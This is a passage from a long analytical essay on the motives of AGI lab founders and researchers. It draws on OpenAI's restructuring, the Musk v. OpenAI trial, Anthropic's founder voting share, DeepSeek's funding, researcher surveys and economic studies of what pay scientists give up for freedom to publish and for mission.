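| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
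| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The old arrangement was better for the non-profit only if the company became enormously valuable. By giving it up, OpenAI's leaders accepted a more certain sum for the charity and let shareholders keep most of the gains from the outcome the company exists to bring about. They did it to keep raising money. OpenAI's lawyers defended the restructuring largely on those grounds in a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general. Investors would have had no reason to care about a cap on their returns if they never expected to reach it, though later investors had lower caps than the first ones.

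### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had paid for into a business that made them rich. Ruwitch (2026) reports that Musk wanted OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft, to pay the non-profit up to $150 billion. He also wanted Altman and Brockman dismissed and the for-profit company dismantled. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw the case out. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found the evidence unclear but let Musk argue that he had donated on condition that OpenAI stay open-source and non-profit.

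The trial's best-known evidence about money came from Brockman's private journal. In 2017 he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Newsday (2026), he testified that his stake was now worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given $29 billion of it to the non-profit. Brockman defended the stake as the product of "blood, sweat, and tears", according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, and testified that his financial interests still came second to the mission.

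Musk's lawyers also relied on other entries from November 2017. Brockman had written that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him", which would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's side read this as Brockman describing what he was about to do. According to OpenAI, Musk was asking Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the non-profit on his terms, which they never agreed to do, and Brockman was worried that it would be a lie to accept and then start a company three months later.

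OpenAI's version fits the longer extracts better, although it chose the extracts. They include a ranking of the options that the two men saw at the time:

1. a for-profit company with suitable controls
2. a non-profit with lots of funding
3. leaving to start something of their own.

Brockman ranked the non-profit second and a start-up of their own third, even though the start-up could have made him a billionaire and the non-profit could not. This doesn't prove that he was indifferent to money, because leaving would also have meant losing the team and the name. But it does suggest that he wanted the billion dollars in addition to the mission, not as the point of it. His private journal, which contains both wishes, deserves more weight than an interview because he had no audience to impress.

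Altman's and Sutskever's positions were less awkward for OpenAI. Altman received no shares in the 2025 restructuring. Sutskever, who left in 2024, confirmed in a deposition that he still had a financial interest in the company and that this interest had grown since he left.

OpenAI accused Musk of the same fault. By its account, he said in 2017 that he needed majority ownership because he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Musk testified that he expected his share of the for-profit company to reflect his position as the biggest backer. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that he gave about $38 million after promising $1 billion. But he also passed up a fortune when he declined the equity OpenAI offered him in its new capped-profit company, which he would have taken if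 he had only wanted money.

The trial ended without a decision on the merits, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and, according to Deseret News (2026), said he would appeal. The case did not settle what anyone's motives were, but it put far better evidence of them on the public record than any interview had.

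### Anthropic's founders leave, and keep the vote

Dario Amodei led safety work at OpenAI and later the team that built the language model GPT-3. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and in 2021 they started Anthropic. He has denied that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree should pursue their own with others they trust.

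ifeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a long report by The Information, gives a harsher account, in which opposition to Altman held the founders together. Someone who often talked to them at the time recalled serious adults saying that Altman would bring about the end of the world. Seven people who had worked with Amodei at OpenAI said that he kept trying to gain more control over the technology. His teams made many of their code libraries and chat channels private, although people at OpenAI usually shared their work. In 2018 he proposed that only companies and governments that respected democracy and human rights should have access to AGI, but other managers rejected the idea because they thought OpenAI could not judge who qualified.

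These moves make sense for someone who fears the technology or wants to control it, but greed explains them poorly. In 2019 OpenAI's safety team worried that the unfinished GPT-3 might already be AGI, and a former executive told The Information that this delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months. Before putting money into Anthropic, one Silicon Valley investor listed as an unusual risk that he did not believe Amodei really cared about making money.

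Anthropic's seven founders split their shares roughly equally, though a chief executive could easily have demanded more than a seventh, as Musk had demanded more than half. Together they owned about $99 billion of stock at the latest private price, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. But when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the founders kept a majority of the vote on most matters put to shareholders, through a special share that carries 50.1% of that vote and is held by a company they own.

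Each founder keeps a say in how that share votes as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. The average founder's holding was worth about $14 billion, so a founder could give away or sell all but $280 million of it and have the same influence. The founders can therefore give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do, without losing any power.

They did let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees get no shares in the company, appoint a majority of the board. They would not have agreed to that if they wanted unlimited control. But they also would not have needed the special share if they trusted other people to look after the mission. Defenders of the share can reasonably say that public shareholders would otherwise press Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety. That argument supports taking votes away from shareholders in general, but it doesn't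 explain why the founders are the right people to receive them.

### DeepSeek and a hedge fund's money

Liang Wenfeng did not have to bargain with anyone for money when he founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had become rich from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares, and the fund paid for DeepSeek. In an interview that year with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, he said that he had talked to venture capitalists, but that they wanted a product soon and a way to sell their stakes, whereas he wanted to put research first.

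Liang said he pursued AGI out of curiosity. He wanted to test guesses about the mind, such as the idea that human thinking is essentially a language process, and he conceded that financial returns could not justify such basic research. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American government restricted their export to China. Liang compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because they can afford one and have people at home eager to play it.

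A founder has good reason to talk like this to a journalist, especially when he is trying to hire young scientists. But Liang was spending a fortune, largely his own, on research he did not expect to be profitable, which is stronger evidence of his motives than what he said. DeepSeek also published the weights of its models, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone could run the models without paying. Still, the spending was less reckless than his piano comparison suggests, because he can't have been sure the research would stay unprofitable, and High-Flyer could also use the chips for trading.

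Liang's position is close to Peter Voss's in the 2000s, but with much more money. Because his first business had already made him rich, Liang never had to give up control to pay for AGI, so nobody can tell from his choices whether he would have kept control or the money. In 2024 he told 36Kr that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem.

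### How researchers became fundraisers

Musk's $38 million made him OpenAI's largest donor in its early years. In 2026 OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion, or about $38 million a day.

No charity has ever worked on that scale, so anyone who wanted to build AGI needed a rich parent company, a personal fortune or many investors. People who had shown little interest in business had to learn it. Sutskever, a scientist, was telling Musk by July 2017 that funding was "the biggest piece that's outside of our direct control". Amodei, whose own investor doubted that he cared about money, runs a company that took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and hoped to raise up to $100 billion by going public. Yudkowsky feared in 1999 that investors would want to keep the code private, and nearly all of them did.

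Relying on investors can change how a founder acts, even one with little interest in money. Eric Ries, an entrepreneur who has advised Amodei on how to govern Anthropic, told The Information that the company's need for expensive chips gives investors a great deal of power, since it has to keep them happy to go on raising money. Investors can't outvote Amodei, but they can decline to buy more shares. Similarly, OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company throughout, but gave up the cap because funding depended on removing it.

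### Did they want the mission or the power?

A founder devoted to building AGI well and one who only wants to control it will both refuse to give up control for money. Yudkowsky's test under Globalism helps to tell them apart, because the devoted founder should accept limits on his own power and be content for someone equally careful to build AGI instead.

Brockman and Sutskever did well on this test, at least in September 2017. They offered to make themselves easy to fire, and their one firm demand, that no single person should control AGI, applied to them as much as to Musk. Hassabis gave up ownership and a good deal of power in exchange for time to do research. Musk did badly. He offered to reduce his control later but wanted it to be absolute at first. When he didn't get it, he left, said that OpenAI would fail, and in 2023 started a competitor, xAI. He would reply that the people who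 refused him went on to build the profit-seeking company he had feared.

OpenAI promised in 2019 that, to avoid a dangerous race, it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing. The promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and briefly discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The talks collapsed within days, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, later testified that he had been very unhappy about the proposed merger.

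Founders of the major labs have split into competing companies, and no major lab has merged with a rival to slow the race. Musk helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google and Hassabis with AGI. Brockman and Sutskever would not trust Musk with it, and Amodei's group left OpenAI because they did not trust Altman. They may all have been sincere, and some of their suspicions may have been correct. But each founder who left concluded that he was the safest person to build AGI, and each split added another company to the race they all said they feared.

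## What do surveys and studies of pay show about researchers' motives?

Emails and court exhibits have revealed the motives of only a few founders, but surveys and studies of pay cover many more people. In surveys, AI researchers and their employers rarely name money as a reason for their work. Studies of pay show that many scientists accept less for work they value, though a large minority of those heading for industry would not give up any pay. None of these surveys measured how much pay AGI researchers would give up to work on AGI.

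### The stated goals of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) tried to list every active AGI project in the world and found 45. Academic teams tended to say they wanted to advance knowledge, and corporate teams tended to say they wanted to benefit humanity. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72.

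They read each project's website, publications and press coverage, and labelled its goals. "Humanitarian" meant building AGI to benefit humanity as a whole, for example by ending poverty or disease. "Intellectualist" meant wanting the intellectual achievement of AGI, or planning to use it for intellectual ends. "Transhumanist" meant hoping to benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI itself. "Profit" meant making money for the builders. Only explicit statements by the project or its members counted. If a company advertised AGI as a product but never wrote that it wanted to make money, it did not get the profit label.

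| Stated goal | Baum's 45 projects, relabelled under the 2020 rules | 72 projects active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | 19 | 38 |
| Intellectualist | 23 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 3 |
| Benefit to ecosystems | 3 | 3 |
| Animal welfare | 2 | 3 |
| No clear goal | 10 | 18 |

The columns add up to more than the number of projects because some projects stated several goals. The apparent shift from knowledge to humanitarian goals comes mostly from the wider search, which found many small companies that Baum had missed. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the same search to 2017, they found 33 humanitarian projects out of 70, not far below the 38 out of 72 in 2020.

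For-profit companies ran 45 of the 72 projects, but only three named profit as a goal. One of these was AGi3, led by Peter Voss, who had taken a software company public. Another three, including the Prague company GoodAI, explicitly rejected profit. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that more companies probably wanted profit than said so.

A mission statement costs a company almost nothing and can attract recruits, customers and sympathetic regulators. A founder who mainly wanted to get rich would be foolish to say so publicly. Earlier writers on AGI had suggested that people might build it for personal benefit or military advantage, yet no project stated either goal. Even the claim to be building AGI can be empty, since the 2020 survey also found many groups that described themselves as AGI projects but showed no other sign of working on it.

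The labels also describe what a project's AGI is meant to do, not why its staff work there. A programmer can join a humanitarian project for the salary, or a hedge fund to pay for her own research. Each project also counts once, so a team of five has the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. A promise that costs money to keep, such as OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, is better evidence than a slogan, at least while the company keeps it.

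### Asking researchers directly

Public documents can leave out researchers' enthusiasm as well as their greed. For *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) read all the AI papers from a 2021 academic conference on games. The researchers typically justified their work by its use to others, such as cutting developers' costs, helping the games business or making new things possible. None mentioned being personally interested in the subject.

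Cook then emailed 114 researchers who had recently published papers on game AI and got 27 replies. Before suggesting any motives, Cook asked respondents to explain in their own words why they had written a recent paper. About half mentioned personal interest, and some were studying games they had played for decades. Nobody mentioned commercialisation. Respondents later rated how much various factors motivated them on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal interest had the highest average, at 4.7, and commercialisation had the lowest, at 1.93 overall and 1.5 among people under 30.

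These researchers sound curious rather than greedy, but Cook treats the numbers as anecdotal because the sample is so small, and scientists may not like to admit that they want money. A researcher with no wish to sell her inventions may also still care a great deal about her salary. Cook adds that games companies dislike risk and that young researchers have few business contacts, so some may have shown little interest in commercial work because nobody had offered them any. The motives of AGI researchers in the 2000s were hard to judge for the same reason.

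Separate ratings can't show what people do when their motives conflict. Someone who gives personal interest a 5 and money a 2 may still leave for a job that pays double.

### What AI researchers expect and want

Most surveys of AI researchers cover the technology and its effects on the world. The answers are indirect evidence about motives, because a person who doesn't expect AGI, or doesn't want it, is unlikely to be working to bring it about.

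According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, 60 of the more than 200 people who registered for the 2011 AGI conference answered questions afterwards. About 85% of them thought AGI would benefit humankind, and nearly half expected it before 2030. Two years earlier, according to the *AGI-09 Survey*, another group estimated the chance of harm if an open-source project, the American military or a profit-seeking company built the first AGI able to pass for human in conversation. They reached no consensus, so even specialists disagreed about how much the builder's motives would matter.

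The wider profession was more divided. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the respondents, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. More than a third thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war.

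In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to asking what researchers want. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when "we" should build it. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

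Respondents disagreed within every profession as well as between professions. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while answers from people in industry varied more. Field gives a figure of 36 for industry respondents who preferred rapid development. This is presumably a percentage, which would amount to five or six people, since only about 16% of the sample worked in industry.

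People's answers about when they wanted AGI were correlated with their beliefs about its danger. Field also asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. Two researchers who care equally about humanity could therefore give opposite answers because only one of them thinks we will be able to turn off a badly behaved AI.

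Only 27% of the sample agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers agreed most, with an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Most of the academics and people in industry are unlikely to have seen their everyday work as the last stage before AGI, so they probably had some other reason for doing it. Field warns that rapid progress may invalidate the results of such surveys within a few years. People already interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to reply, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

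The survey shows how much researchers can differ over AGI, but not how many would sacrifice anything for it. A researcher can want AGI built as fast as possible and still prefer to work at a bank, while another can answer "never" and still join a frontier lab because she thinks it will build AGI whether or not she joins.

AI experts are more hopeful than other people about the technology's effects. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 73% of experts but only 23% of the American public expect AI to be good for jobs. For medical care, the figures are 84% and 44%. This optimism could have drawn experts into the field, but it could also come from working there or from not wanting to think badly of a well-paid job.

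In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own employees and American adults mostly the same questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026). A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
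| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The typical employee's answers imply that the American economy will grow by 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the typical adult's. In both groups, though, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong.

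These expectations are typical of singularitarians, and they make it more believable that frontier lab staff see their work as unusually important. Employees might exaggerate in a survey run by their employer, but they have no obvious reason to invent the prediction that AI will soon do most of their own job.

The same forecast about AI can lead one employee to bargain hard for shares and another to stop saving. The published findings cover what staff expect AI to do, and the survey would have needed a question about pay to distinguish these two employees.

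### Two offers to the same scientist

Economists have studied how much pay scientists give up for work they like, a difference known as a compensating wage differential. Science is a good place to look for one because some companies let their researchers publish discoveries and choose their own projects, while others keep results secret and assign the projects.

Comparing average pay at the two types of company fails because the people differ too. The best scientists can get both high pay and freedom, so an open company may pay more simply because it hires better people. Two hypothetical biologists, each with two job offers, illustrate the problem.

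| | Offer that allows publishing | Offer that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Gifted biologist | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Average biologist | $54,000 | $72,000 |

Suppose the gifted biologist and the average one would each earn 25% less at a company that lets them publish than at a secretive one. The gifted biologist takes the open job at $90,000, giving up $30,000 a year, so she values publishing, along with anything else that is better about that job, at $30,000 or more. The average biologist takes the secretive job at $72,000, having decided that publishing wasn't worth giving up $18,000 a year. Someone who compared only their salaries would wrongly conclude that the freedom to publish comes with $18,000 more in pay.

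Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, collected real data of this kind. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were finishing a job search, and kept the 66 who had more than one research offer. Between them they had 166 offers, with an average salary of a little over $60,000. His method amounts to this equation:

ln(salary) = a + d × P + e

Here a is the level of pay that a scientist can command, which is the same for all of her offers. P is 1 if the job allows publishing and 0 if it doesn't, d is the effect of that permission, and e covers everything else. When Stern compares two offers made to the same scientist, a cancels out, so he doesn't need to know how good she is.

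When Stern compared job offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid roughly a quarter less. The estimated effect on log pay was −0.27, and e^(−0.27) is about 0.76. When he ignored who had received each offer, permission to publish seemed to make almost no difference to pay. Respondents also ranked their offers by freedom to choose projects, and only 16 of 53 ranked the best-paid job first.

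The result rests on few cases, because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing and perhaps a dozen forbade it. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. Companies that forbid publishing may also differ in ways he didn't measure, such as longer hours or duller colleagues. And publishing can help a scientist get a better-paid job later, so the lower salary may be partly an investment. Stern tried to account for this by controlling for promotion prospects and stock options, and the discount remained.

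If Stern's theory is right, the discount also understates how much scientists like to publish. A company that takes part in open science learns of new discoveries sooner, which makes its researchers more productive, and it may share some of the gain with them. If biologists would accept 35% less to publish, but the company shares gains worth 10% of salary, the measured discount is only 25%. In a very profitable industry, the shared gains could be large enough that no discount appears in the pay data.

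### Which scientists accept less?

Stern's estimate is an average, so a few enthusiasts could account for much of it. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, therefore asked 1,400 young life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept for industry jobs that differed only in how much they could publish. A scientist who would accept $80,000 with publishing and $100,000 without it values publishing at $20,000. The answers varied widely, and some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

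Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, extended the work to more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of extra pay. But more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay.

Students who wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society asked for more pay to give up publishing, while those who cared more about money asked for less. Students who thought themselves very able, or who trained at top universities, also asked for more, and they wanted higher salaries even in jobs that let them publish. High pay and love of the work can go together, because gifted people can ask for both. A frontier lab that pays a researcher millions may be paying for rare ability, so her salary alone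 doesn't show that she came for the money.

People also choose careers that suit their motives. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that doctoral students who preferred industry cared less about the scientific way of life than those who preferred universities, and more about salary and access to resources. As AGI research moved into companies, it probably began to attract more people like them. But an interest in resources isn't always an interest in wealth, since a researcher may join a frontier lab to use the biggest computers for research.

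These answers about pay are stated preferences, and naming a price in a questionnaire is easier than turning down a real $20,000. A student who has never earned a full salary may also not know what she would miss. Stern studied real offers, but his sample was much smaller. The findings are most convincing where the two methods agree, and both show that many scientists put a substantial price on the freedom to publish.

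### Why frontier labs are harder to study

Stern could measure how much pay biologists gave up for more freedom because they often had to choose between the two. A researcher who wants to build AGI may not face that choice, because the job she would like best is often also the best paid.

Suppose a university offers a researcher $150,000 a year and a frontier lab offers her $900,000, including shares. If she takes the lab job, we learn very little about her motives, because she would take it even if she disliked everything else about it, as long as the extra $750,000 a year outweighed her dislike. We would learn more if she had also turned down a trading firm that paid even better. What researchers do when a rival offers far more money is therefore better evidence of their motives than how much the labs pay.

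She may still be accepting a hidden discount, even though she earns six times what the university offered. If the lab would have had to pay her $1.2 million to do equally hard work on advertising, she is accepting $300,000 a year less because of its mission. To measure that discount, an economist would need offers to the same person for similar jobs with and without AGI. Stern also found a hint of the same problem in biology, where jobs with cutting-edge equipment seemed to pay more, though the pattern disappeared when he left out academic offers. In AI the equivalent is compute, and the companies with the most of it can usually afford the highest salaries.

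Secrecy makes salary comparisons harder to interpret. Many frontier labs keep much of their research private, so a scientist who leaves a university for one may gain the chance to build AGI but lose the chance to publish. If she would accept 20% less pay to build AGI but wants about 25% more to make up for not publishing, the two cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and she asks for the same salary. Someone who compared only her two salaries would wrongly conclude that she cared about neither building AGI nor publishing.

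Shares are another difficulty, because a researcher and an economist may value them very differently. Pay can also rise after the first offer. Like Stern's data, Greg Brockman's 2016 list of rival offers compares offers made to the same person, but an economist who relied on it would have concluded that Ian Goodfellow gave up a lot of pay, when apparently he did not.

Sauermann and Roach's method may therefore suit AGI researchers better than Stern's, because it doesn't need the labour market to supply the right pair of offers. A survey could ask for the lowest total pay, shares included, at which someone would accept each of these jobs, with the same colleagues, computers, prestige and freedom in all of them:

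- building AGI at the lab she trusts most;
- building software at a company with no interest in AGI;
- the same software job, in a world where an equally careful lab is certain to build AGI without her.

If she answered $500,000, $900,000 and $550,000, she would be asking for an extra $400,000 to leave AGI to chance, but only $50,000 to leave it to somebody equally careful. Most of the extra $400,000 would then be for the outcome. If the third figure were also $900,000, she would mainly want to build AGI herself, whether out of curiosity or for the glory.

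## What do researchers do when a rival offers far more money?

Since 2023, AI companies have been running a crude version of such a survey with real money, by offering their rivals' researchers several times their current pay. Some refused, some accepted, and a few accepted but went back within weeks. Economists call this a natural experiment, because events rather than an experimenter decide who faces which choice. Only one thing changes in a good natural experiment, but these offers nearly always came with a different boss, different computers and shares in a different company. Reporters also hear about moves more often than refusals, because a researcher who refuses has no new job to announce.

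### The letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Jones's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) describes the heads of Microsoft and Salesforce leading a "feeding frenzy" for the staff.

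Many employees also had money at stake in a pending tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell some of their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the deal, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Its reporter also understood that a venture-capital firm had helped draft the letter. *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (South China Morning Post) reported that Thrive continued with the deal, assuming Altman would return.

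An employee who hoped to sell $2 million of shares would probably lose the sale if the directors held firm, and her remaining shares might become worthless. She should sign if she cared only about money, but also if she was loyal to Altman, or if she thought OpenAI was the best place to build AGI and could see it falling apart. She risked very little by signing once most of her colleagues had, because the main danger was being left behind in an empty company.

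The threat was partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays a Business Insider report that staff did not want to work for Microsoft, which they thought was bureaucratic, and worried they would lose money if they went. Altman returned within days, and the tender went ahead.

The signatories also complained that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Almost nobody on the staff accepted this. But the directors had barely explained why they dismissed Altman, so even an employee who would have given up her shares for safety had little reason to think that safety required her to. The letter would have been much better evidence of motives if the board had guaranteed the tender offer without Altman and most employees had signed anyway.

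### Meta's offers and Altman's memo

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began hiring for a new superintelligence lab at Meta, often approaching researchers himself. The lab's leader, Alexandr Wang, joined through a deal in which Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of his data-labelling company, according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*. Fortune (2025) cites estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world could push the best models forward, which helps explain the high bids. But Ma (2025) reports that Altman put the number who could make key discoveries in superintelligence at "many thousands".

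Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff bonuses of up to $100 million, according to Oninvest's *'Missionaries will beat mercenaries'*. The blog Finance Foggle (2025) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman "dishonest" and said the figure applied only to a few senior leadership roles. Two of the recruits, Lucas Beyer and Trapit Bansal, denied getting bonuses of that size. Both companies had an interest in how large the offers seemed, because a huge figure made the people who stayed at OpenAI look nobler and might lead Meta's thousands of other engineers to ask for the same.

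Altman said at first that none of his best people had accepted Meta's offers. Then Meta hired four senior OpenAI researchers within a week, according to Quartz, and he wrote to his staff. Futurism quotes him as conceding that Meta had got "a few great people for sure", though he said it had gone a long way down its list. He wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that he was proud of how mission-oriented the industry was.

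The rest of the memo was about money. Altman told the researchers that OpenAI was reviewing pay across the whole research organisation, which Gizmodo took as a quiet admission that the mission might no longer be enough. He also saw "much, much more upside to OpenAI stock than Meta stock", according to TheFly, so he evidently expected even mission-driven researchers to care about the value of their stock.

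Anthropic's Dario Amodei, by contrast, refused to match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop, and he said that people were staying anyway. A researcher who stays after her employer matches a bid may be staying for the money, so refusals at Anthropic are better evidence of other motives than refusals at OpenAI are. Anthropic's engineers were still well paid. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) puts the typical package for a junior engineer there at $250,000 in salary and $125,000 in stock options. Anthropic's shares were also rising fast.

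### How refusing can be the richer choice

Altman's point about stock matters because turning down a larger offer can be a good investment even when it looks like a sacrifice. Suppose a researcher at a private lab earns $1 million a year. Over the next four years she is also due shares worth $20 million at today's price, all of which she loses if she leaves. A rival offers her $50 million in cash over the same period.

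At today's share price she would be turning down $50 million to keep $24 million, but she thinks the shares may be worth much more by the time she has earned them. A newspaper might still report that she had given up $26 million for the mission.

| What happens to her lab | Her estimate of the chance | Value of her shares | Shares plus four years' salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does very well | 50% | $100 million | $104 million |
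| Its share price doesn't change | 20% | $20 million | $24 million |
| It fails | 30% | Nothing | $4 million |

The expected value of these outcomes is $58 million, $8 million more than the rival's offer. Turning down the offer makes her more money on average if she expects the shares to reach more than 2.3 times today's price. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so somebody who turned down Meta in June did not need to be wildly optimistic to expect a gain of that size.

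She takes a risk, because she has a 50% chance of ending up with less than $50 million. A cautious person with the same forecast would take the cash. She may therefore have refused because she is comfortable with risk or confident in her lab, not because she prefers AGI to wealth.

If she has already earned her shares, however, she keeps them wherever she works, so she gives up $46 million if she stays for $4 million in salary when a rival offers $50 million.

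### Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

For a few months, the strongest known example of researchers refusing such offers was a start-up called Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati had founded with five others. In July 2025 Wired reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees and that nobody had accepted. According to Wired, one offer exceeded $1 billion over several years, and others ranged from $200 million to $500 million over four years. Meta replied that it had approached only a handful of people and that the details of the one large offer were wrong.

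The Wall Street Journal identified the man with the largest offer as Andrew Tulloch, who had stayed at Facebook in 2016 when he was worried about OpenAI's pay. It said his package could have reached $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called that description ridiculous. Tulloch refused the offer, but he joined Meta in October 2025. His start-up said he left for personal reasons. His final terms are not public, so he may have held out for more money, changed his mind about the start-up, or had other reasons.

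The Thinking Machines employees who refused Meta's offers in July gave up less money than it seemed. Their start-up had just raised about $2 billion, a record for a first funding round, and they owned shares in a tiny company that could plausibly grow tenfold. Meta, already worth more than a trillion dollars, had less room to grow. But a start-up's prospects can fade within a year, and then the money and the mission both give employees reasons to leave. Two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

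Meta also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever had started after leaving OpenAI and which investors valued at $32 billion. Sutskever refused to sell. Meta then hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Sutskever took over the job and said he and his team would "keep building safe superintelligence".

Sutskever and Gross faced the same bidder at the same company and chose differently. This is about the closest this contest comes to a controlled comparison, but their circumstances still differed considerably. Sutskever had founded the company to pursue his own research, and selling it would have meant handing that research to Zuckerberg. Gross was better known as an investor and entrepreneur, and had less reason to care which lab tested Sutskever's ideas. Sutskever also still held a stake that could rise in value, so although he turned down a guaranteed payout,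 he may not end up with less money.

### Who stays and where people go

Famous cases may be misleading, so it helps to look at data on many employees. SignalFire (2025), a venture-capital firm, used public LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many employees were still at each company after two years. Its figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki counted how many people joined each lab for every one who left.

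| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Arrivals for each departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in spring 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, and its staff might well be the most devoted. But SignalFire counted all employees, including recruiters and sales staff, and for Meta it had to use the whole company. It published the figures in May 2025, just before Meta made its largest offers, so they show how people behaved when offers were more ordinary. Huxiu's *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026) reports that 13 of Thinking Machines' 42 founding staff had left by July 2026. That leaves 69% after about a year and a half, which looks quite normal next to SignalFire's figure of 67% for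 OpenAI after two years.

Zeki's ratios depend heavily on growth. A lab that starts the year with 100 researchers, loses 10 and finishes with 200 must have hired 110, or 11 for each departure. A lab that also starts with 100 and loses 10 but finishes with 110 has hired only 20, or two for each departure, even though its staff are just as loyal. Since 2022 Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%, which could account for a good part of the gap between their ratios.

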